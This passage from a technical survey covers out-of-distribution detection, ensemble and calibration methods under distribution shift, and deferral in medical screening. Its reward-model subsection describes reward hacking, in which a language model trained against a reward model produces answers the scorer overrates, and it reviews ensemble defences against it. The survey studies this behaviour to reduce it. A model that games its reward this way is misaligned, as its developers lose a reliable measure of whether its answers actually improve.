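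The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the training examples of that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but made a CIFAR-10 network more than 10% less accurate on altered or newly sourced pictures of its training classes. A Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the familiar training data grew, because the plausible models' predictions became more alike.

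A formula shows what is missing. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. Familiar data can at best reveal $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones come from the same distribution moved to mean 2. A density model that describes the familiar numbers perfectly detects the others with an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, reaches 92%, because it treats every larger number as more suspicious.

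### Replies and combined scores

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of detection. Jaeger and colleagues wanted detectors to catch a classifier's failures, and doubt about the label is the right thing to measure for that purpose. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup deserves low confidence, even though it is familiar, because several labels could fit. The objection to measuring this doubt applies to papers in which detectors are said to recognise where an input comes from, and to users who believe that they can.

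The oracle experiment also does not establish that its errors are "irreducible", as Li and colleagues call them, because their oracle was linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. They describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector. The example of the dogs and cats does not depend on the boundary's shape, since no boundary can separate features that coincide.

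Another response is to combine signals that fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues had tested ViM and a plain sum of MSP and Mahalanobis distance, and neither was consistently better than its parts. CORE, which appeared in 2026 and does not address their paper, starts from a similar diagnosis. It splits the feature vector $h$ into a part along the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it:

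$$h = h_{\parallel} + h_{\perp}, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \frac{h^{\top} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The logit of the predicted class depends only on the first part. Yang and his co-authors found that the remainders of familiar images from one class tend to point in a common direction, and that the remainders of unfamiliar images do so less. CORE therefore scores an input by adding its negative energy to the cosine of the angle between its remainder and the average direction for the predicted class, after putting both on the same scale. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, near and far, for four of the five networks they tested. ViT and Swin are transformers.

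| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Energy | 80.3% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.5% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| ViM | 80.3% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

The best of the older scores varies from network to network, so it is hard to choose one before seeing the unfamiliar inputs. CORE avoids the collapses and also improves near-OOD detection on the Swin network, where it raised the AUROC on NINCO from 84.4% with energy alone to 90.9%. A refined version of the Mahalanobis distance did equally well there.

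Some of the collapses come from the experimental set-up. On ImageNet, the methods that need training examples received only about 1% of the training set. With the full set, the nearest-neighbour score on the ViT rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, and CORE's average lead over the refined Mahalanobis distance on the three ImageNet networks was about 1.6 points.

The argument about wrong questions also applies to CORE. It computes both of its signals from the same feature vector, so if a network gives dogs the same features as cats, their remainders will match too. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, CORE scored 77.4%, while energy alone scored 79.2%. Yang and colleagues name such closely related classes as the method's limit.

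### When detection is learnable

Zhen Fang and five co-authors (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a better algorithm could overcome these difficulties. Their learner sees $n$ labelled examples $S$ of familiar data and picks a rule from a set $\mathcal{H}$, for instance all the classifiers that a given network can represent. The rule must classify familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. Let $R_D(h)$ be the average loss of rule $h$ when $D$ describes both kinds of input. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

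$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D\big(A(S)\big)\Big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every $D$ in an agreed collection. With enough familiar data, the learner has to come close to the best rule available, at a rate that does not depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

If the collection contains every possible $D$, no algorithm can do this, except in trivial cases. Suppose, for example, that only two images exist, $a$ and $b$, and that familiar data contain them equally often. In use, 80% of inputs are unfamiliar. These all look exactly like $a$ in world A and exactly like $b$ in world B.

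| Rule | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject $a$ only | 10% | 90% |
| Reject $b$ only | 90% | 10% |
| Reject both | 20% | 20% |
| Accept both | 80% | 80% |

The best rule in each world has an error of 10%. But the training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot identify the best rule, even with a million more examples of the familiar kind.

The example relies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs that look alike. Fang and his co-authors proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two never overlap. Their result applies when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the rules have limited complexity, as they do for any network of fixed size. For a training set of any size, some familiar distributions are so varied that most of their inputs are missing from it, and the learner cannot distinguish those inputs from unfamiliar ones.

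The theorems require success on every $D$ in the collection, so narrowing the collection can make detection learnable. One positive result applies when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the set of rules is sufficiently rich. The learner can then accept exactly the inputs it has seen. With 100 possible inputs and 10,000 examples, this rule would wrongly reject at most about 0.4% of familiar inputs on average, however they are distributed. The number of possible digital images is also finite, but it is about $10^{7398}$ for colour images of CIFAR's size, so the guarantee is useless there without further assumptions. Another positive result assumes that some available rule makes no errors and that the density of the inputs stays between fixed bounds, which prevents large regions of familiar inputs from going unseen.

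A camera above a conveyor belt may come close to such conditions, because the normal product varies little and a defect changes its appearance, but a car on a public road does not. The theorems also assume that the learner trains only on in-distribution data. Outlier exposure and broad pretraining break that assumption by providing information about other data. On near-OOD data, pretraining has raised AUROC more than most changes to the scoring function have.

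## Ensembles and calibration after pretraining became standard, 2020 to 2026

In the 2019 study of uncertainty under dataset shift, ensembles mostly did better than temperature scaling, but all the networks tested were trained from scratch. Since then, practitioners have increasingly fine-tuned large pretrained networks for their own tasks. Researchers have also tested explanations that the 2019 study left open, beginning with the claim that its Bayesian methods did poorly only because they were approximate.

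### Exact Bayesian inference under covariate shift

Two papers from 2021 tested that claim with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses gradients to move between probable settings of the weights. If it runs long enough, its samples come close to the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) presents HMC as a tool for studying that posterior, not as a practical method. The HMC networks outperformed even large deep ensembles in a range of evaluations but were less robust to distribution shift than conventionally trained networks.

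*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reported the same weakness and traced it to linear dependencies between the input features, which leave some combinations of weights undetermined by the training data. Izmailov and his co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson had defended the Bayesian view of ensembles a year earlier.

The simplest case is a pixel that is black (zero) in every training image. The weight attached to that pixel never affects the output during training, so the data contain no evidence about it and its posterior equals its prior. If noise brightens the pixel in a test image, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies the noise by a different random weight.

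The general case works the same way. Let $c$ be a vector of length 1 such that $c^{\top}x = 0$ for every training input $x$. Adding any multiple $t$ of $c$ to the incoming weights $w$ of a first-layer unit makes no difference on the training data:

$$(w + tc)^{\top}x = w^{\top}x + t\,c^{\top}x = w^{\top}x$$

If the prior is normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $t$ keeps that variance however many training examples there are. A shifted input $x'$ with $c^{\top}x' = \delta$ adds a random term $t\delta$ to the unit's input, with standard deviation $\sigma|\delta|$. Suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training, the prior variance is 1, and noise raises each of these pixels to 0.1. The random term then has a standard deviation of 1, which may be as large as the signal from the rest of the image. Averaging the networks' predictions does not cancel these terms,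 because ReLU units set negative inputs to zero.

Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem, because the decay shrinks towards zero any weight that the data leave undetermined. An ensemble of networks trained this way avoids it too. Izmailov and colleagues also show why many approximate Bayesian methods avoid it, so the approximations were an advantage in this respect.

Defenders of Bayesian inference can blame the prior, under which large weights on unused pixels are plausible. Izmailov and colleagues proposed new priors that made the networks more robust to many kinds of covariate shift. But if someone must first choose a prior that suits the shift, exact inference is not enough on its own, contrary to the original claim.

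### A larger network or an ensemble

In the 2019 study, wider networks had not reproduced the benefit of an ensemble, so extra weights alone did not seem to explain it.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. They found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to shift. Disagreement between ensemble members, by any measure they used, did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on OOD data. The ensembles' performance on OOD data depended strongly on their performance on familiar data, so they had no "effective robustness", meaning performance under shift beyond what their results on familiar data would predict.

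The two findings are compatible because adding filters is only one way to enlarge a network and does not always improve it. Abe and colleagues' result weakens the explanation that ensembles work because their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but averaging several networks is still a practical way to improve predictions. The choice between an ensemble and a single larger network depends on whether a larger network is available and which option requires less compute.

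### Why fine-tuned networks disagree too little

The members of a classic ensemble differ because they start from independent random weights. If they all start from the same pretrained weights, fine-tuning moves them only a short way, and they tend to settle in the same basin of the loss, as Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) explain in *Asymmetric Duos*. Ensembling several fine-tuning runs can still help, but the gain is much smaller than for networks trained from scratch.

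"Model soups" show how close such networks are. A soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks instead of their predictions. Averaging the weights of networks from separate basins can produce a very poor network, because the average may lie on the high ground between them. Within one basin the loss $L$ is approximately convex, or bowl-shaped, so for networks with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$,

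$$L\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L(\theta_m)$$

By this measure, the averaged network is therefore at least as good as its ingredients are on average, and it takes no more compute to run than one of them. But a soup gives only one prediction for each input, so there is no spread of predictions to estimate uncertainty from.

Another substitute that takes less compute, the shallow ensemble, has several copies of only the last layer or layers. It helps less, and less consistently, than a full ensemble, which agrees with the 2019 result for dropout before the last layer.

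Zhou and colleagues instead add a much smaller network, the "sidekick", that has its own pretraining. They fine-tune the two separately and combine their logits with two weights:

$$z_{\text{duo}}(x) = T_{\text{large}}\, z_{\text{large}}(x) + T_{\text{small}}\, z_{\text{small}}(x)$$

They fit both weights on validation data to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If the sidekick is too inaccurate to help, its weight can fall to zero.

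Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, and the large network's logit for "cat" is 3 above its logit for "dog". If the sidekick also favors "cat" by 2, the combined gap is 3.3 and the confidence is 96%. If it favors "dog" by 2, the gap is 2.1 and the confidence is 89%. The answer is "cat" both times, but the disagreement lowers the confidence.

In one of their pairs, the large network has 89 million weights and an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1%, and the small one has 9 million weights and an accuracy of 79.7%. Running both takes about 11% more computation than running the large one alone, whereas adding a second large network would double the computation.

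Zhou and colleagues paired each of four large networks with smaller "sidekick" networks and tested the pairs on five image datasets, two of which contained natural distribution shifts. Accuracy improved consistently once the sidekick added about 10% to the computation, while the smallest sidekicks occasionally lowered it slightly. In almost every case, the pair was better than the large network alone at separating correct from wrong predictions. This improvement remained when they kept the large network's answers and used the pair only to compute confidence, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain it. Calibration hardly changed because they had already applied temperature scaling to the large networks.

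The tests covered only image classification and did not include unknown classes. They support using a sidekick to catch a classifier's mistakes with little extra compute, but not yet to recognise objects that neither network has learned.

### Reward models and shared errors

Reward models are a harder test for ensembles. To train a language model on human preferences, developers first train a reward model to score answers, using examples of which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. As its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, the scores become less reliable. The scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

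Training against a reward model causes a covariate shift, because each answer still has a correct score. Unlike lens blur, which damages images regardless of a network's weaknesses, this shift favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the scores of one answer and $\bar{R}$ their mean. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

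$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The following invented example has three reward models and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.5, 0.8, 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
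| Bad, overrated by all three | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The plain mean ranks the second answer above the first, and both cautious rules correct the order. Neither rule helps with the third answer, because the models agree on the wrong score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such agreement occurs in practice. They used ensembles of reward models to train language models and to choose the best of several answers. Training a language model to score well on one reward model did not raise its score on another that had learned from the same data, so a single reward model was unreliable. Ensembles did better, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained from different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed.

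Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several kinds that remained because every member made similar errors. Different starting weights cannot correct a bias that all the members learn from the same preference data. The separately pretrained ensembles worked better, but they also take more compute because each member needs its own pretrained language model.

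Later work has mostly looked for reward-model ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one language model as a shared encoder, adds a separate linear layer for each reward function and takes the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles based on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear layers. It also cites work that averages the weights of several reward models. All three designs save computation by sharing pretrained weights, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this sharing will also make the members' errors more alike.

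*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, at least without additional information about out-of-distribution answers. Image OOD detectors trained only on in-distribution data have the same limitation.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

The evidence on calibration at first looked more encouraging, because calibration seemed to be improving along with accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the leading image models of the time, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors and more robust to distribution shift.

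*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested whether this trend had continued. It compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin and a vision transformer, ViT) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of these were made artificially, using 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two contained natural photographs. ImageNet-V2 was collected later by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

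On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much larger expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

As corruption became more severe, the newer networks made more errors, but their average ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE was between 0.022 and 0.037 lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was between 0.016 and 0.051 higher. In both groups, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens calibration in an overconfident network but partly offsets the initial miscalibration in an underconfident one. The lower ECE therefore does not show that the newer networks detected the shift.

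Hekler and colleagues' medical tests suggest that the effect comes from training rather than network design. They fine-tuned four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. When they damaged the skin images in 15 ways, calibration error again rose with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the earlier robustness mainly to extensive pretraining on images similar to ImageNet. But the study did not separate pretraining from the rest of the training recipe, and the older ViT had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

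Long training can still make pretrained models overconfident. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a vision transformer, an eight-billion-parameter language model and an image network trained on CIFAR-10. In all three, expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in training or fine-tuning, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

### When temperature scaling makes severe shift worse

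Underconfidence on clean images can act as a safety margin, which temperature scaling removes. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and is right on 86% of clean images, with 77% confidence. A temperature of about 0.67 raises its confidence to 86%. The table shows how the same temperature could affect confidence on badly damaged images.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap |
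|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9 points | 86% | 0 points |
| Badly damaged | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 68% | 8 points |

Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and three other, more flexible correction methods also worsened calibration at those levels. For ConvNeXt, correction improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on the more difficult ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT benefited on both datasets, though less on ImageNet-A.

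Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, found both outcomes at the highest severity. The table gives the ECE before and after correction, averaged over three runs. The last column shows their own method.

| Network and images | No correction | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, clean | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, severity 5 | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
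| ViT, ImageNet, clean | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ViT, ImageNet, severity 5 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling reduced the WideResNet's calibration error on damaged images but more than tripled the ViT's. Hekler and colleagues' ViT had the same basic design, yet scaling improved its calibration on natural shifts, so the design alone does not determine whether scaling is safe. Without labelled examples of the shift, a user cannot easily tell in advance whether scaling will help or hurt.

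TrustMix adjusts its correction to each input, using an OOD score. In the main version this score is the Mahalanobis distance $D(x)$, and the network's own prediction gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g(D(x))}}$$

where $g$ is a small network that can only rise as the distance grows. The remaining weight goes to a fallback prediction, which for a classifier is built from the average logits on the training data. TrustMix fits $g$ on clean validation images, some of which are more unusual than others. On the ViT it lowered the ECE at severity 5 without improving the overall quality of the probabilities, as measured by log-likelihood. An ECE of 0.192 on damaged CIFAR-100 images is also still large. Ziomek and colleagues stress that the fallback is an assumption about how to predict far from the data, which the data themselves cannot supply.

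### Natural shifts and 420 networks

Artificial corruptions do not always predict the effect of natural changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Mélanie Roschewitz and three colleagues therefore tested calibration on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new scanners for mammograms, different stains on tissue samples, camera traps in new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 networks, some from random weights and others from pretrained models such as CLIP.

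The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the team applied. In a further test, the team attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than network size. The best correction methods significantly improved even the fine-tuned networks.

For single networks, the most effective step was to add some unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the familiar ones, to the data used to fit the temperature. Photographs of textures helped even with medical images. This is like a mild form of outlier exposure that changes only the temperature. On several tasks, the added images improved calibration under shift but worsened it on familiar images, so the gain probably comes from lowering the network's confidence in general rather than from detecting the shift.

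With every correction method, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their individual members. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned networks with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. Scaling after averaging was often better on familiar data and worse under shift, likely because disagreement between members lowers the average confidence and a temperature fitted afterwards raises it again.

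These results support ensembles more strongly than one might expect from the argument about shared starting points, but the team drew the three members at random from a pool of models with different designs and different pretraining. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuning one pretrained model three times would work as well. They also leave the objection from Abe and colleagues unanswered, because the team compared ensembles with their individual members, not with a larger network of similar accuracy.

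### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 encoders meant to work across many regions and sensors, mostly pretrained on satellite and aerial images or on ordinary photographs. The team kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using four sets of labelled images. It then added artificial cloud and shadow at five levels, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it.

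On clear images, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost the same accuracy and calibration. At the third level of cloud, mean accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%. The team fitted each temperature on 400 clear images, and the table shows how temperature scaling affected the average ECE.

| Pretraining | Clear images, no scaling | Cloud, no scaling | Cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
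| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Encoders pretrained on images from the same field became more overconfident than the others. This may be because their features changed less when the images were damaged, so the classifier's confidence fell less. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and the two groups of encoders also differed in design, size and training recipe.

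Ensembles reduced the error at the third level of cloud, but much of it remained. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at that level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same fixed encoder, so if cloud distorted the features, all five received the same distorted input. The experiment did not test an ensemble of five separately pretrained networks, which would take much more compute.

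Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest on clear images, but this gain shrank towards zero as image damage increased, because many of the wrong predictions had high confidence. The team suggests using signals from the features to decide when to abstain, but has not tested this.

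## Detection and deferral in medicine, driving and industry, 2017 to 2026

Clinics and factories can send a case to a person when a network's prediction is uncertain, a step called referral or deferral. Its usefulness depends on how many of the network's errors reach that person and how many cases the person must examine to find them. Referral did little for satellite images under heavy cloud, but results from medical studies are more mixed.

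### Referring uncertain scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect it on 35,126 photographs of the back of the eye and tested them on another 53,576. They used Monte Carlo dropout to find the images on which the outputs varied most, and referred those. Referring 20% of the images raised accuracy from about 87% on all the images to at least 90% on the rest.

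Out of 1,000 images, the network would misclassify about 130. Referring the 200 most uncertain images to doctors would show them about 50 of these errors, leaving about 80, the majority, among the other 800 images. Referring 200 images at random would pass on only 26 errors, so selecting by uncertainty about doubles the number doctors see.

Referral also helped on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images, where referring 20% raised the AUROC for detecting mild disease from 0.936 to 0.956. For mild disease on the original test images, choosing referrals by the same network's confidence with dropout switched off gave worse results than choosing them at random, at referral rates up to about 30%.

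Leibig and colleagues then gave the networks 49,101 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Dropout uncertainty did not clearly separate these from the retinal test images. The boundary between a healthy eye and a mildly diseased one is unclear, so the networks were also uncertain about many real scans. A second model, trained to reconstruct the network's features, separated the two groups. Referral based on dropout uncertainty worked for difficult scans but was unreliable for images that were not scans.

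A more recent simulation, *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (2026), reports larger gains. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.1% when 10% of cases were referred and to 98.2% when 20% were. The table shows both studies' results as errors per 1,000 images.

| Images | Referred | Errors without referral | Errors left with the machine | Share of errors referred |
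|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 200 | 130 | 80 | 38% |
| Skin lesions | 100 | 76 | 44 | 42% |
| Skin lesions | 200 | 76 | 14 | 81% |

These figures cover only the cases that the system did not refer to doctors. They do not show whether doctors diagnosed the referred cases correctly. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) also argues that reporting accuracy after referral leaves out the burden on clinicians.

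### Diseases and patients missing from the training data

Some patients have a disease that the classifier never learned. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied 14,427 cases photographed with ordinary digital cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as known classes and 199 rare conditions as unfamiliar ones. This tests near-OOD detection with real unknown classes, as the 2019 comparison did with bacterial DNA.

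The team divided the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing. Their network had one output for each common condition and one for each of 68 rare training conditions. The OOD score was the total probability of the rare ones:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in \text{rare}} p_j(x)$$

An extra term in the loss trained the network to tell common from rare conditions as groups.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
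|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One output for all rare conditions | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| One output per rare condition | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five varied networks | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

The team chose the ensemble's members from 40 networks with different pretraining and losses, because fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network differ too little. Even this ensemble had an FPR95 above 60%. Detection kept improving as the team added rare conditions to the training data, so adding more might improve it further.

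*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) used hospital records instead of images. Its networks took data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The MIMIC-III dataset covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU covered 38,072 at hospitals across the United States.

First they simulated corrupted data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A useful uncertainty score should rise as the value becomes more extreme, but for most methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and ordinary ensembles, detection fell far below chance as the factor grew. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts this behaviour for ReLU networks far from their training data.

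Ulmer and colleagues then left whole groups of patients out of training. Newborns were the only group the methods could distinguish from the rest. The table gives the results for three groups in MIMIC-III and omits one Bayesian method that trained poorly. On ordinary test patients, the AUROC for predicting death was about 0.84 or 0.85.

| Group left out | Detected as unfamiliar | AUROC for predicting death |
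|---|---|---|
| Newborns | yes | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| Emergency admissions | barely better than guessing | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Elective (planned) admissions | no | 0.86 to 0.88 |

The emergency patients are the worrying case because predictions for them became worse without a warning. Part of the decline may have come from training on far fewer examples, since the emergency patients left out of training made up 87% of the data.

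### Catching unfamiliar inputs or catching errors

The methods did not flag the elective patients as unfamiliar, but the predictions for them were as good as usual, so flagging them would only have wasted a doctor's time.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Joris Guérin and three co-authors make much the same case as Jaeger and colleagues, but for run-time monitors, which check a network's predictions during operation and discard unsafe ones. They call the task of catching wrong predictions out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and the best OOD detector was not always the best at catching errors.

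Suppose a network correctly labels 95% of 900 familiar inputs and 60% of 100 blurred ones. It makes 45 errors on the familiar inputs and 40 on the blurred ones. A perfect OOD detector would discard all the blurred inputs, removing 40 of the 85 errors but also 60 correct answers.

Judging monitors by errors requires labelled examples on which the network fails. A monitor tuned to those failures may miss ones nobody anticipated, which are the main reason to use an OOD detector. The network may also answer correctly on an unfamiliar input by luck. Guérin et al. have the stronger case where developers can collect realistic shifted data, as hospitals often can.

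### Mammography in routine screening

Researchers have tested deferral on a much larger scale in breast-cancer screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged as normal the examinations it rated highly unsuspicious. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert. It left unclear examinations to the radiologists, with no tag or alert.

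After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the study was not randomised, and at least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

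The software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, 59% of those in the AI group. Radiologists found 20 cancers among them, a count that excludes any cancers missed by both the software and the radiologists. Radiologists still read every examination, so the study does not show what would happen if the software worked alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated from the same data that leaving the normal-tagged examinations unread would keep most of the gain in detection and cut recalls by 15% relative to the control group.

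Sarah Verboom and colleagues used past mammography examinations from Utrecht to test a stricter form of deferral, in which the model decides alone only when its prediction is certain enough. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they set the thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. The model decided 38% of cases, and radiologists read the remaining 62%. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and the recall rate hardly changed.

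The machine's AUROC was 0.96 on the cases it marked as certain and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty measure identified the harder cases. On the certain cases, the machine found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists.

People can also defer to the machine. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) analysed 130,838 past mammograms and included one arrangement in which the AI made the final decision in uncertain cases. Another arrangement combined the AI's decision with the radiologist's, which raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, from 54.8% to 83.9%.

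All three studies concern examinations that are hard to judge. A low or high cancer score does not show whether the scanner or the patient resembles those in the training data.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

As with the rare errors on MNIST, false alarms can outnumber genuine ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal inputs that it rejects. The share of alarms that are genuine is

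$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

A detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and rejects 5% of normal ones would be excellent on most near-OOD benchmarks. But if 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, then in 100,000 inputs the detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD ones and also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Genuine alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
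|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

The last row matches the dermatology data, where rare conditions made up about 20% of cases, although no detector there was nearly this accurate. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were out of distribution, the detector would have to reject fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs for half its alarms to be genuine. Checking a false alarm takes a radiologist a minute or two. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, about one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis (204 of 2,233), which was well worth the effort. But a car whose camera takes ten images a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds, too often to brake each time.

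### Roads and steel mills

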